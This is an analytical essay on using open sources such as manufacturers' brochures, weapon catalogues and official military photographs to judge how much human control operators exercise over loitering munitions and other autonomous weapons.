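# Public media, official imagery and press material as evidence of how military AI systems are operated

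## What must be shown about a weapon's operation, and who publishes the evidence

Armed forces use software to steer weapons, recognise targets and sort intelligence, and they keep most of the details secret. Researchers, journalists, lawyers and diplomats therefore learn about these systems mainly from open sources (material anyone can lawfully obtain), such as company brochures, ministry press releases, official photographs, video of tests and strikes, trade journals and published inquiries. They usually want to know about human-machine interaction, which is how people and a weapon or its software divide the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets, and what the people see and do while the system runs.

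### Automation, autonomy and the loop

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the political scientists Bode and Watts (2023) follow the roboticist Alan Winfield in describing automation as a machine running through a fixed, preprogrammed sequence. The Phalanx, a short-range gun that defends warships against missiles, is a familiar example. Once its crew puts it in automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Autonomy means that a machine performs a task without human input, and the word usually implies more latitude than automation. An autonomous machine uses sensors to monitor its surroundings, and its software chooses among several courses of action toward a goal that people have set.

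The choice between "automated" and "autonomous" is partly political. British military doctrine called the Phalanx "automated", as Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the UK Parliament. The ministry has since withdrawn that doctrine. US delegates at the United Nations have described air defence systems as defensive autonomous weapons. Officials may prefer "automated" because it sounds familiar and predictable, but the crew does the same job under either name.

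In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains the Israeli Harpy, the weapon that writers most often use as an example of autonomy. The Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that crashes into its target. A crew launches it into a chosen area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off. Before launch, people have judged that active enemy radars are military objectives, compiled the library and set how confident a match must be, but they have not chosen which radar the Harpy will attack.

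That fits the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), in the working paper behind the article, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second piece of software does not count. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system the most commonly cited. They add that there is no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a given machine is a fully autonomous weapon, and that most writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

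A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the particular strike. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade 300, says its weapon works this way. The munition weighs about 2.5 kg, fits in a backpack and flies about 10 km. A soldier watches its camera feed, approves the strike and can call it off if, say, a civilian walks into view.

A person is "on the loop" when the system will attack unless that person stops it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, gives the example of the French Crotale air defence system, which detects and tracks targets automatically and leaves the operator a limited time to override. In the trade-press passage she quotes, however, the operator can override the software's choice of sensor, which is not obviously the same as being able to stop the system from firing.

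Writers also draw the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" in different places. Bode and Watts print a table of control levels that puts a person who approves targets found by the system "on the loop", but they report that manufacturers advertise much the same arrangement as "human-in-the-loop". A reader therefore also needs to know what the person approves and what happens if the person does nothing.

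Decision-support systems sort data and propose or rank targets, and people then order the attack with whatever weapon suits. According to Bode, Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with AI analysis of drone video, is among the most reported cases, along with systems in the Ukraine and Gaza wars. Hepworth and colleagues describe a program that makes no recommendations and only merges sensor feeds into one picture for commanders, though they grant that this picture can still influence what commanders decide. Unlike a munition, software of this kind leaves no wreckage.

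### Three dimensions of human control

In 2020 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly examined how people can control an autonomous weapon. Control is difficult, they argued, because something in the environment triggers the weapon, so the user who activates it does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) proposes combining three kinds of measures. People can limit the weapon itself, through the types of target, the time and area of operation, and the means of shutting it down. They can control the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it operates. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene.

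Bode and Watts call these the technological, situational and decision-making dimensions of human control. They treat limits on time and area as situational, whereas Boulanin and colleagues count them among the weapon's own parameters.

The technological dimension is partly visible from outside. Photographs and wreckage show sensors, antennas and warheads, and manufacturers publish ranges, flight times and intended targets. But photographs cannot show the target library or the confidence level required for a match. Events on the situational side are often easier to document, since an investigator can establish where and when a strike happened and who lived nearby. But the investigator cannot tell from the point of impact what boundary the crew set, so a strike far from any house may reflect a carefully drawn boundary or luck.

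Decision-making leaves the least evidence. It happens, sometimes within seconds, at a control station (the tablet, laptop or console an operator uses to supervise the weapon). Even with a clear photograph of that station, analysts still have to work out what its screen ought to show.

Bode and Watts, by contrast, set the technological dimension aside in their own study because they judged that open sources reveal too little about technical capabilities and rules of engagement (the orders, usually secret, that say when and how force may be used). They concentrated on the other two. This is awkward for decision-making, because much of their material is what companies publish about the operator's role, and Watts himself told Parliament that open sources do not allow anyone to verify that role in authorising a strike. The design of a control station does limit what an operator can do. If the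 station has no video link, nobody looked at the target through the weapon's camera, but the presence of a link does not show that anyone did.

### Why it matters who chose the target

The operator's role matters legally because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. If a commander picks a particular rocket launcher in advance, people can complete all four tasks before launch. When the weapon selects the target, people can still decide beforehand that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the weapon's software, not a person,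 checks in flight whether the object under the sensor is a launcher.

Sari concludes that a machine may perform part of the duty, provided people can predict how it will do so and account for it afterwards. The ICRC disagrees. It treats activation as the start of the attack and wants users to satisfy themselves at that moment that every strike that might follow will be lawful. Sari objects that this reasoning would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

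This disagreement affects what evidence an investigator needs. On the ICRC's position, the investigator looks mainly at what the user knew at launch and what limits the user set on area, duration and target type. On Sari's, the investigator also looks at how the matching software performed during the flight, and would need the weapon's own data to do so. In both cases, the investigator must first establish whether a person or the weapon picked the target.

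Governments are arguing over the same point under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers any weapon that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, even if a person set the target's parameters. Because coverage depends on what a weapon can do, a brochure could be decent evidence that a future treaty would cover it, but poor evidence about any attack.

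AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, published in The New Indian Express (2026), reports that the convention's 128 member states agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years, after some had objected to the word "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. It adds that the instrument's legal form will stay undecided until the drafting ends. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

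### From a function to its use

Much confusion about these weapons comes from sliding between five claims.

1. *The system has the function.* A technical description or a test can support this. Talk of what is feasible cannot. AeroVironment officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", which concerns what engineers could build.
2. *The armed force received it with the function.* Two munitions with the same airframe can carry different software. The UK has ordered Switchblade 300s, but news of an order does not reveal the version inside. A manual, a contract or a captured example might.
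3. *Someone switched the function on.* Until then it is a latent capability, something the system has or is said to have but which may sit unused in the field. A photograph of a Phalanx on deck does not show which mode the crew selected. Even for the Harpy, Bode and Watts found it unclear whether any force had fielded it in an autonomous mode.
4. *The rules allowed its use.* Rules of engagement are seldom public, and published policy is a weak substitute. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that Watts considers ambiguous and possibly elastic.
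5. *The crew used it in this attack.* Here one needs a record of the attack itself, such as the weapon's log, a recording of the control screen or detailed testimony from the crew. In 2022 a Ukrainian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, said that Ukraine already conducted fully robotic operations without human intervention. The remark, as Bode and Watts quote it, identifies neither a weapon nor an attack.

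Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and the uncertainty compounds. In a hypothetical case, an analyst is certain that a munition's design includes autonomous attack, but thinks it 80% likely that the delivered version has it, 70% likely that the unit switched it on if it was there, and 50% likely that the crew relied on it in a given strike if it was on. The chance that the strike was autonomous is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. The calculation leaves out whether the rules allowed the crew to use autonomous attack, because crews can disobey orders and proof of use would not prove permission. An analyst who wants to hold a commander responsible still has to show permission separately.

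### Who publishes, and what they gain

Armed forces hold the records that would settle most questions about how a weapon is operated, so outsiders rely on other sources. According to Watts, the catalogues he and Bode have compiled draw on marketing and press releases from manufacturers, press releases and factsheets from defence ministries, reports by non-governmental organisations, and news from reputable international outlets. Recent wars have added large amounts of video from fighting units, as well as claims by the opposing side.

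Bode and Watts note that manufacturers have a commercial interest in promoting the idea that automation makes weapons more precise. They also note that advertisements tend to show operators in clean, orderly surroundings, although soldiers with a backpack munition will be working under stress near the front line. A company can also advertise different degrees of autonomy to different audiences, and at least one manufacturer, Turkey's STM, changed its wording after a UN report about its product.

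Ministries want to deter enemies, reassure voters and allies, attract recruits and defend their budgets, and during treaty talks they have a reason to stress human control. They can also provide the best evidence, since they know how their weapons are operated. The United States once briefed the UN expert group on its Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, which protects bases from attack from the air, and explained the automated functions and what the operators do. Watts suggests this as a template for other disclosures. But it was the owner's account, and it concerned a defensive system, where a government has comparatively little to hide or apologise for.

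A unit that posts its strikes online may want to raise morale, attract donations or impress its own command, and it has little reason to post the misses. Journalists gain readers and reputation from disclosures, but they often depend for access on officials and sources who have their own aims. UN panels, academics and campaign groups depend on their credibility, but some also want a particular law. Bode and Watts, for example, call for a binding treaty and published in collaboration with Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons. This is no reason to dismiss their findings, which include plain statements of what they could not establish, but a careful reader will check for errors that favour the case for a treaty.

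Adversaries have the most obvious motive to mislead, since they may want the enemy's weapons to look indiscriminate, useless or both. But they also recover wreckage and capture intact equipment, so they sometimes hold physical evidence that nobody else outside the owner's forces can examine.

### How far evidence should move an opinion

A motive to mislead does not make a statement worthless, and an honest statement may carry little information. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it enters the calculation through odds:

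odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, as an invented example, that manufacturers print "autonomous attack" in the brochures for 90% of the systems that crews use that way and 60% of the systems that crews don't. The phrase is then 1.5 times as common among systems used autonomously. Suppose also that an analyst initially thinks it 20% likely that crews use a certain munition autonomously. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be used autonomously, and 18 of those would have the phrase in their brochures. Of the other 80, 48 would have it too. So 18 of the 66 systems with the phrase would be used autonomously, which raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

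The brochure hardly changes the estimate, even if it is truthful, because the phrase is common among both kinds of system. A flight log that shows no operator approval might change it much more. If such a log turned up for 95% of autonomous attacks and, because of recording faults, for 5% of the rest, the ratio would be 19 and the same analyst's estimate would rise from 20% to about 83%.

In the brochure example, the phrase's absence is stronger evidence than its presence. Only 10% of systems in autonomous use lack the phrase, compared with 40% of the others, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the estimated probability of autonomous use from 20% to about 6%. This holds only while makers print the phrase freely. Once they begin deleting it to avoid bad publicity, its absence is no longer informative.

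An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Two independent items, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 36%. If the second item is a news story whose author copied the brochure, the estimate stays at 27%, where it was after the brochure alone, however many outlets run the story.

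## Catalogues compiled from brochures, press releases and the defence press

Researchers surveying many weapons rarely have access to the technical files, so they collect what companies, ministries and trade journals have published about each weapon and set it out in a standard form. The resulting catalogue shows which functions manufacturers offer and often which states have bought the weapons. Bode and Watts compiled one for their 2023 study of loitering munitions, covering 24 weapons from companies in 10 states. At least 16 states had acquired some of these weapons.

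### Choosing the weapons and filling in the entries

Bode and Watts chose the weapons deliberately rather than at random. To cover the established producers, they included eight Israeli weapons and four American ones. They added weapons from newer producers, including China, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey, and made sure to include weapons that had seen combat. They also kept three that never entered service: the British Fire Shadow, which was cancelled, and the American Battlehawk and South Korean Devil Killer, which did not attract enough orders.

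They left out armed groups' weapons and Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136, of which Russia had reportedly ordered at least 2,400. Their reasons were that too little was public about the automation in the Iranian weapons, and that it was doubtful whether the Shahed, which flies to preset coordinates, is a loitering munition. They kept two Taiwanese weapons despite large gaps in the public information about them. Percentages calculated from this sample therefore do not describe loitering munitions worldwide.

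*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) gives each weapon an entry with ten fields. Nine cover the manufacturer, users, range, launch method, sensors and warhead, variants, development status, history and intended targets. The tenth covers automation under three headings, "autonomous attack", "human control over targeting" and "autonomous flight". The catalogue mostly quotes its sources instead of coding the information as earlier surveys did, so readers can see who used which words. Its footnotes are web addresses, all of which worked on 5 January 2023.

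The compilers used manufacturers' marketing, ministries' releases, press reports, other catalogues and open-source intelligence from social media. Where possible, they filled each entry from manufacturers' and ministries' material first, because press reports can be mistaken or deliberately misleading. Native speakers of Mandarin and Russian helped with the Chinese and Russian weapons.

Where the compilers found nothing, they wrote "NDA", for "No Data Available". This is better than a blank, which a reader might take for a "no", but the label covers several situations. The Devil Killer's list of users is marked "NDA", although the same entry explains that the weapon failed to win any orders. The Kargu-2's wingspan is also marked "NDA", although it is a quadcopter and has no wings. Anyone counting these entries to measure official secrecy would first have to sort them by cause.

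### The Kargu-2 entry and its footnotes

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, weighs about 7 kg, and one soldier can carry and launch it. Watts and Bode write under "autonomous attack" that analysts "at one time" described it as hitting static or moving targets using image processing and machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing every rule by hand.

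The footnote cites a profile on the trade site Airforce Technology. Similar phrases appear in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), which Watts and Bode cite elsewhere in the entry, and in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018). The MilitaryLeak page reads like STM's sales text and ends with a paragraph on the company's founding. The "analysts" were probably repeating the manufacturer, in which case the three pages count as one piece of evidence.

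The wording also changed as it was repeated. In the 2018 text, one soldier can deploy and operate the drone "in both autonomous and manual modes". By 2020, the text had the soldier carrying the drone in both modes, which makes no sense because the modes are ways of operating it.

Another change may have done more harm. According to sUAS News, soldiers could use the drone against threats "without entering the risky areas". The Airforce Technology profile contains a very similar sentence, except that soldiers can destroy targets "without human intervention". If the second sentence was adapted from the first, a promise to keep soldiers out of danger became a description of a weapon that attacks by itself. STM (2025) still advertises that the Kargu removes the need to "deploy human elements" in dangerous areas, and in the same passage it describes the drone as completely under the operator's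 control. Watts and Bode cite the Airforce Technology profile several times, but they did not copy "without human intervention" into the entry.

The entry's section on human control traces how STM's language changed. An STM video from April 2018 advertised autonomous "fire-and-forget" attacks on coordinates that the user enters, and showed the drone's software detecting a parked pick-up truck before the drone struck it. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2s might have attacked fighters in Libya without human supervision. In a press release that July, STM said that every mission was under "the complete control of the human operators" and that the drone was autonomous only in navigation.

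Bode and Watts think the company changed its wording but not the drone's functions. The timing makes this plausible, though they had not examined the drone and so could not rule out a change in its software.

STM's chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, denied that the drone could launch fully autonomous attacks. In the main study, Bode and Watts quote him as saying that the company's AI was "mostly used for navigation purposes". In the catalogue, Watts and Bode include the rest of his sentence, which says the technology is also used for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". The longer quotation is more useful because Güleryüz was trying to play the technology down. His remark that it tells people from vehicles therefore deserves more weight than the same claim in a brochure.

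Several of the entry's sources also describe the "Kargu", while the entry is for the Kargu-2, which Watts and Bode call an updated version. A function of one version may not exist in the other. One of these sources, Shephard Media's *STM's Kargu passes precision strike test*, is a short report of a company announcement.

The other problem is that web pages change. Watts and Bode quote STM's product page as advertising an "automatic target recognition system". The list of capabilities on the current page, STM's *KARGU*, has a "Target Recognition System" without the word "automatic", though the page's address still contains "autonomous tactical multi rotor attack UAV". Most of the footnotes link to live pages rather than archived copies, so readers can no longer check some of the quotations.

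The Harpy entry relies even more heavily on the manufacturer. Ten of the 13 footnotes in its field on automation lead to web pages or promotional videos from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the weapon. IAI advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and has had little reason to hide this, since the weapon attacks radars. But the entry's history field mentions a later datalink that lets people designate targets remotely, so the operator's role varies between versions of even this standard example of an autonomous weapon.

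### What the 24 entries add up to

All 24 weapons appeared to have some automated or autonomous navigation. Usually the munition flies itself to an area and circles there while an operator watches and can redirect it. Manufacturers advertise most as needing a person's approval before a strike, and for a majority, Bode and Watts found a claim that the operator can abort an attack under way. At least eight had software for recognising targets or objects, according to advertisements or other descriptions. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters pieces of metal and is meant mainly for killing people.

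The warhead figure is probably the most reliable. Buyers need to know what a warhead does, a company would gain little by misdescribing it, and investigators can examine one in the wreckage.

The figure for recognition software is much weaker. One of the eight weapons is the Devil Killer, whose software Watts and Bode infer from a September 2012 newspaper report that the munition could "automatically find what it will strike during its flight". No armed force ever ordered it, yet Watts and Bode use the eight weapons to support a statement about "currently fielded" munitions.

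The Harpy is not among the eight, although it picks its own target. Presumably Bode and Watts were counting software that recognises objects in camera images, whereas the Harpy matches radio signals. The Russian Lancet-3 is missing as well, though they name it and the Kargu-2 as the only two munitions for which they found any reference to AI. "Eight of 24" is therefore not a count of the munitions that can find their own targets. The absence of a claim about the other 16 also does not show that they lack recognition software. If every claim is true, the share with such software is between a third and all of them, and if some manufacturers exaggerated, it could be less than a third.

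A small error in the study's table of weapon types shows how much the classification depends on judgement. The table gives totals of 3 anti-radiation weapons (built to attack radars), 8 anti-armour weapons and 13 anti-personnel weapons, but lists 3, 9 and 12 names beside them. The Polish Warmate accounts for the difference, because the study lists it as anti-armour and the catalogue lists it as anti-personnel. Both choices are defensible, since the manufacturer offers it with either kind of warhead, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the study's conclusions. But a weapon's main target is fairly simple to classify compared with its autonomy.

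The study and the catalogue also disagree about whether the Taiwanese Chien Hsiang has a camera. This disagreement matters more for human control, because an operator could look at the target before impact only if the munition had one. In the study, Bode and Watts group the Chien Hsiang with the Harpy as a munition without a camera. In the catalogue, Watts and Bode list electro-optical and infrared cameras alongside its radio seeker.

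The entry for the Israeli Harop contradicts itself. The sensor field lists only cameras, but analysts quoted further down describe a weapon that homes in on radar emissions by itself. IAI says an operator selects the target on video. Watts and Bode print both accounts without choosing between them, which is honest but leaves the reader to guess whether the analysts had confused the Harop with the Harpy.

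### Earlier surveys and newer databases

Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen studied autonomy on a larger scale before Bode and Watts did. Their SIPRI report, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), covers 381 systems. They asked what each machine does autonomously, such as moving, so they could compare a guided missile with a ground robot without first deciding whether either was an "autonomous weapon".

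Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, coded 284 weapon systems for 18 capabilities that she classed as autonomous, and published her main findings in 2016. Coding systems this way lets researchers count them and follow trends, but it hides the sources' original wording, so readers have to trust the coder or consult the database. Readers can no longer consult Roff's database, which Bode and Watts found had disappeared from the university's website.

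Roff told the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, that nobody really knows what "select" means in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and asked whether it means "detect". The answer affects how many systems count as autonomous. For example, a munition that detects three vehicles and waits for an operator to choose one would count if "select" means "detect", but not if it means choosing the target.

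*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, instead defines autonomous weapons as those that rely on sensor data, "rather than direct human input", to find a target and attack it. This definition avoids the word "select" but doesn't specify how much human input would stop a weapon from counting as autonomous.

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022), written for PAX and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes ten examples in prose. Four are loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, and one, Agile Condor, is a computer rather than a weapon. Bode and Watts summarise the survey as finding that loitering munitions could operate for longer, over larger areas and against more kinds of target. Ten hand-picked examples can illustrate such a trend but cannot establish how widespread it is. Watts and Bode also cite Kayser's survey as a source in their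 Harpy entry, so agreement between the two catalogues is not fully independent.

Watts and Bode (2021) had already used much the same method for air defence in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*. The introduction gives the number of systems as 28, but the contents page lists 27. At least 60 states had operated them. Each entry has a single field for automation and none for human control, which the loitering munitions catalogue later added. The entries also give response times where these are public, such as five to six seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper, a gun that protects ships from missiles. Response times are useful evidence because they limit what an operator can do, whatever the manufacturer claims. If the whole reaction takes six seconds, the crew has less than that to study a target and object to firing.

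These surveys record what manufacturers advertised between roughly 2016 and early 2023, and are now historical records. Newer databases cover more kinds of weapon and add items faster. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*, the campaign's research team tracks both existing weapons and those that companies have only announced. The cover of the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) uses six pictures from the website Autonomous Weapons Watch, including ones of an uncrewed Israeli boat and a South Korean ground vehicle.

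They have not improved the evidence about operators to the same degree. In its round-up for 2023, Stop Killer Robots noted that Azerbaijan "reportedly used" Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh that September, but this doesn't show what the crew did. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the campaign concedes that there are "not yet verified reports" of weapons choosing a target and deciding where and when to attack without human approval. A verified report would help the campaign's case, so the admission carries some weight.

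Automated databases bring a new source of error. In May 2025 STM announced its first export contract for Kargu drones with armour-piercing warheads. The OECD's *Turkey's STM KARGU AI Drone Secures First Armor-Piercing Export Deal* (2025), an entry in its monitor of news about harm from AI, classifies the sale as an "AI Incident". The explanation, labelled "AI generated", treats deployment and export as "realized harm" and refers to the drone's "use as an autonomous weapon system".

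An export contract is not evidence that anyone was hurt, and STM had advertised the same drone as operating entirely under human control. STM may have been wrong about that, but the software that produced the entry used no better information. A researcher who counted the incidents in such a database would include arms deals in the total.

### Selling autonomy

A House of Lords committee heard that manufacturers "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and play them down under international scrutiny, according to a 2018 report quoted by Bode and Watts. STM's change of wording fits this pattern. However, much of the confusion arises even when companies' wording stays the same, because they use "autonomous" for functions that leave the choice of target to a person.

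The Warmate's manufacturer, for example, advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" on *selected* targets, using video tracking. Elbit Systems of Israel calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous and, in the same sentence, says that it strikes "operator-designated targets". In both cases the advertised autonomy seems to be largely terminal guidance, in which a person marks the target and the munition steers itself there. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Bode and Watts quote, says more generally that the autonomy companies boast of often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that an operator has identified.

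The Israeli company UVision has described its Hero-30 in two ways. One brochure lists autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual operation "depending on mission requirements". A 2022 brochure, published with the German arms company Rheinmetall, lists the same modes but adds that the weapon "always retains the Man-In-The-Loop" and needs manual control for the attack. The addition may be a correction for European readers, or the first brochure may have been referring only to flight, but the two texts don't show which.

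Companies advertise autonomy more freely when a weapon shoots down missiles. Thales advertises that the Goalkeeper performs "the entire process from surveillance and detection to destruction" automatically, including the choice of the next target. DefendTex, an Australian company whose small drones attack people and vehicles, used the claim that they "will never be autonomous" as a selling point. These statements reflect a real difference between the weapons, but also what each company thinks its audience will accept.

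STM's newest product shows how hard it is to establish the operator's role, even with several documents from one company. The Kargu can now carry a radio-frequency seeker, a sensor that finds transmitters such as air defence radars and the controllers of enemy drones. STM's brochure *Loitering Munition System KARGU* states that the drone detects these transmitters "autonomously" and neutralises them "under man-in-the-loop control". STM's product page states in one place that the operator steers the drone to the target by camera, and in another that the drone will navigate towards a "selected source" and dive on it, without specifying who selects the source. Defence Industry Europe's trade report *STM unveils RF seeker-equipped KARGU drone as new counter to FPV threats* describes the seeker as "autonomously guiding the munition" to the transmitter. The Kargu is moving towards the way a Harpy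 works if the operator only confirms a signal that the seeker has found, but not if the operator flies the drone by camera.

The manufacturer is also not always reliable on basic facts. The product page gives the Kargu's maximum dive speed as about 150 km *per second*, an obvious error, while the brochure gives 150 km per hour. The page describes the seeker's development as "ongoing" in one paragraph and the seeker as integrated in another.

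Bode and Watts preferred manufacturers to the press as sources, and whether they were right depends on the question. The manufacturer knows a system's weight, range and warheads best, and its customers will check those figures. A trade journal often has only the company's announcement, as the Kargu footnotes show, so using the original at least avoids copying errors.

The preference for certain publishers is harder to defend when the question is what the operator does. A company that fears bad publicity will print "man-in-the-loop" whether or not crews inspect each target, so the phrase is very weak evidence that they do. Statements that go against the speaker's interests or that a customer could test, such as a response time or the absence of a camera, are more useful. For this question, a catalogue would do better to rank individual statements by these criteria than to rank publishers.

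### From brochures to norms of human control

Besides listing functions, Bode and Watts argue that building automation into loitering munitions has set precedents for how little human control is acceptable and has helped to make such weapons normal. They believe that what states buy and use can change norms, or shared expectations about proper conduct, without open debate.

The compilers attach three qualifications to their data. First, public information has gaps, so readers should treat the entries as indicative, not definite. Second, "autonomy" means different things to different people, and manufacturers may exaggerate it. Third, the rules of engagement are unknown, and latent capabilities may not be used. The air defence catalogue has nearly the same qualifications.

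These caveats are candid and sufficient for a list of advertised functions, but they protect the conclusions less well because the study becomes less cautious as it goes on. The summary says that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing human approval, but by the end of the findings, most manufacturers "clearly require" it. A manufacturer may design a munition so that someone has to approve the strike, but the armed force decides how carefully a soldier must check before approving it. The same passage says that "the loitering munitions we examined" appear to have a latent capability to select and strike targets without further human intervention. The catalogue lists recognition claims for at least eight of them, but software that recognises a truck does not necessarily decide to attack it.

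A larger problem is Bode and Watts's claim, in their introduction, that sensor-based targeting "has already reduced" the control people have over specific targeting decisions. After case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, they describe the quality of that control as uncertain in their conclusion. Nobody can be sure that control has declined without knowing how much of it operators exercise.

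The catalogue also has no baseline, since it contains only loitering munitions. An infantry unit without a Switchblade might use a mortar, whose crew cannot watch the target through the shell or call the shell back. Compared with that, a munition with a camera and an abort button could increase control over the individual strike. Bode and Watts could answer that such munitions fly further and stay in the air longer than a mortar shell, so that soldiers use force in places they know less well, and that an operator under fire may approve whatever the software proposes. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what operators do, and brochures contain almost no evidence of that.

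Brochures are better evidence of what companies think they can say in public, which is also part of a norm. STM's revisions in 2021 suggest that the company saw "autonomous attack" as a liability once the UN panel had drawn attention to it. Bode and Watts noted that the newer advertising no longer mentioned machine learning. On its current page, STM again promotes "deep-learning-based computer vision", this time for swarms of Kargus that detect and classify objects, share out tasks and maintain "target prioritization". In *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, Yaylali reports for the defence publisher Janes that STM confirmed a sale to a European NATO country as part of an "autonomous systems project".

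STM still states that the operator fully performs the strike. This suggests that the company sees little harm in advertising software that finds and ranks targets, as long as a person appears to make the final decision. To find out whether other manufacturers set the same limit on what they advertise, researchers would have to compare archived copies of their brochures from year to year.

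## Photographs and recordings of operators at their controls

A photograph or video can show a real person at a real control station, whereas a brochure describes what an operator should do. Most published stills of operators come from the armed forces. The United States releases a great many and also publishes the rules its military photographers follow, so outsiders can work out how a picture reached the public and what may have been left out.

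### From the camera to the public archive

The US Department of Defense's instruction *Visual Information (VI)* (2011, amended 2018) sets out the basic rules. It requires each service to keep combat camera units, whose photographers can work alongside troops in action. These units must document "the entire scope" of American military activity in wars, crises and joint exercises. Commanders must also decide which pictures they need "to support established themes and messages" and assign photographers accordingly. This second duty works against the first, because few commanders would support a message with pictures of failed launches or bored operators, which a complete record would include.

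Photographers number and caption their pictures and send them to a central archive. Staff check them for classified information, and someone with release authority reviews the unclassified ones, in the theatre of operations unless that would cause delay. The public can find the cleared pictures on the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service (DVIDS), a website the Defense Media Activity operates for all the services, according to the site's *Privacy & Security* page. The Department of War (2021), as the department now calls itself, says in a notice that its pictures are in the public domain unless it states otherwise, so news sites, companies and academics use them freely.

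A separate office reviews written material from both the department and the defence industry. The Department of War says the review is meant to ensure that released information is accurate and "represents the department's official position". If an American contractor's text agrees with an official press release, the same reviewers may have cleared both.

The record number on each picture gives outsiders a rough way to estimate what share of the pictures taken were published. It consists of the date, a letter for the photographer's service, the photographer's personal code and four final digits. The first digit counts the day's scenes or assignments, and the other three give the approximate order of the pictures within a scene. *CDAO CAPT M.X. Lugo Facilitates "DoD GenAI Use Cases and Acceptability Criteria"* (Payne, 2024) shows a session on generative AI in Washington. It is the last of five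 pictures published on the site, and its number ends in 1525. If Payne followed the rule, this was roughly the 525th picture from the day's first assignment, and the public got about one in a hundred. Payne may instead have copied the camera's running count, in which case this estimate is of little use.

The same entry dates the picture to 22 February 1894, although the site posted it on 22 February 2024. The record number begins with 94, so it contains the same mistake. A matching record number therefore doesn't independently confirm a picture's date.

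The instruction forbids anyone to add, remove or change people, equipment or scenery in a picture. Photographers may correct contrast and colour, and they may mask part of an image for security or privacy if the masking is obvious and the caption mentions it. The Department of Defense's *Visual Information Style Guide* (2018) adds that photographers must label any scene they stage a "photo illustration". The instruction requires captions to mention cropping, but the guide lets photographers trim "irrelevant background space" without comment. A photographer with no interest in human control might consider a second operator at the edge of the frame irrelevant and crop them out. The guide also says that one major news outlet temporarily banned all of the department's pictures after staff passed off altered ones as genuine.

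These rules cover staging by the photographer and later changes to the picture, but they do not stop a unit from loading a practice scenario before the photographer arrives or turning a screen away from the camera. Both are ordinary security precautions, and nobody would have to disclose them.

A new Department of Defense instruction, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds rules for generative AI. ExecutiveGov reports that official images made or edited with generative AI should cite the AI, and that staff should approve the output before release. The Marine Corps is stricter. Its communication staff may not release photorealistic AI imagery to the public, according to *SI Ethical Use*, a guide for marines from Semper Admin Portal.

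The standard clearance notice does not help distinguish a photograph from an illustration. The U.S. Air Force posted a promotional graphic about generative AI with the usual notice that "this photograph" is cleared for release. The entry lists the camera, lens and shutter speed as "N/A". An ordinary entry, such as Kubitza (2026) in *Davies Delivers*, lists the camera model and exposure settings in the same fields, so they are worth checking.

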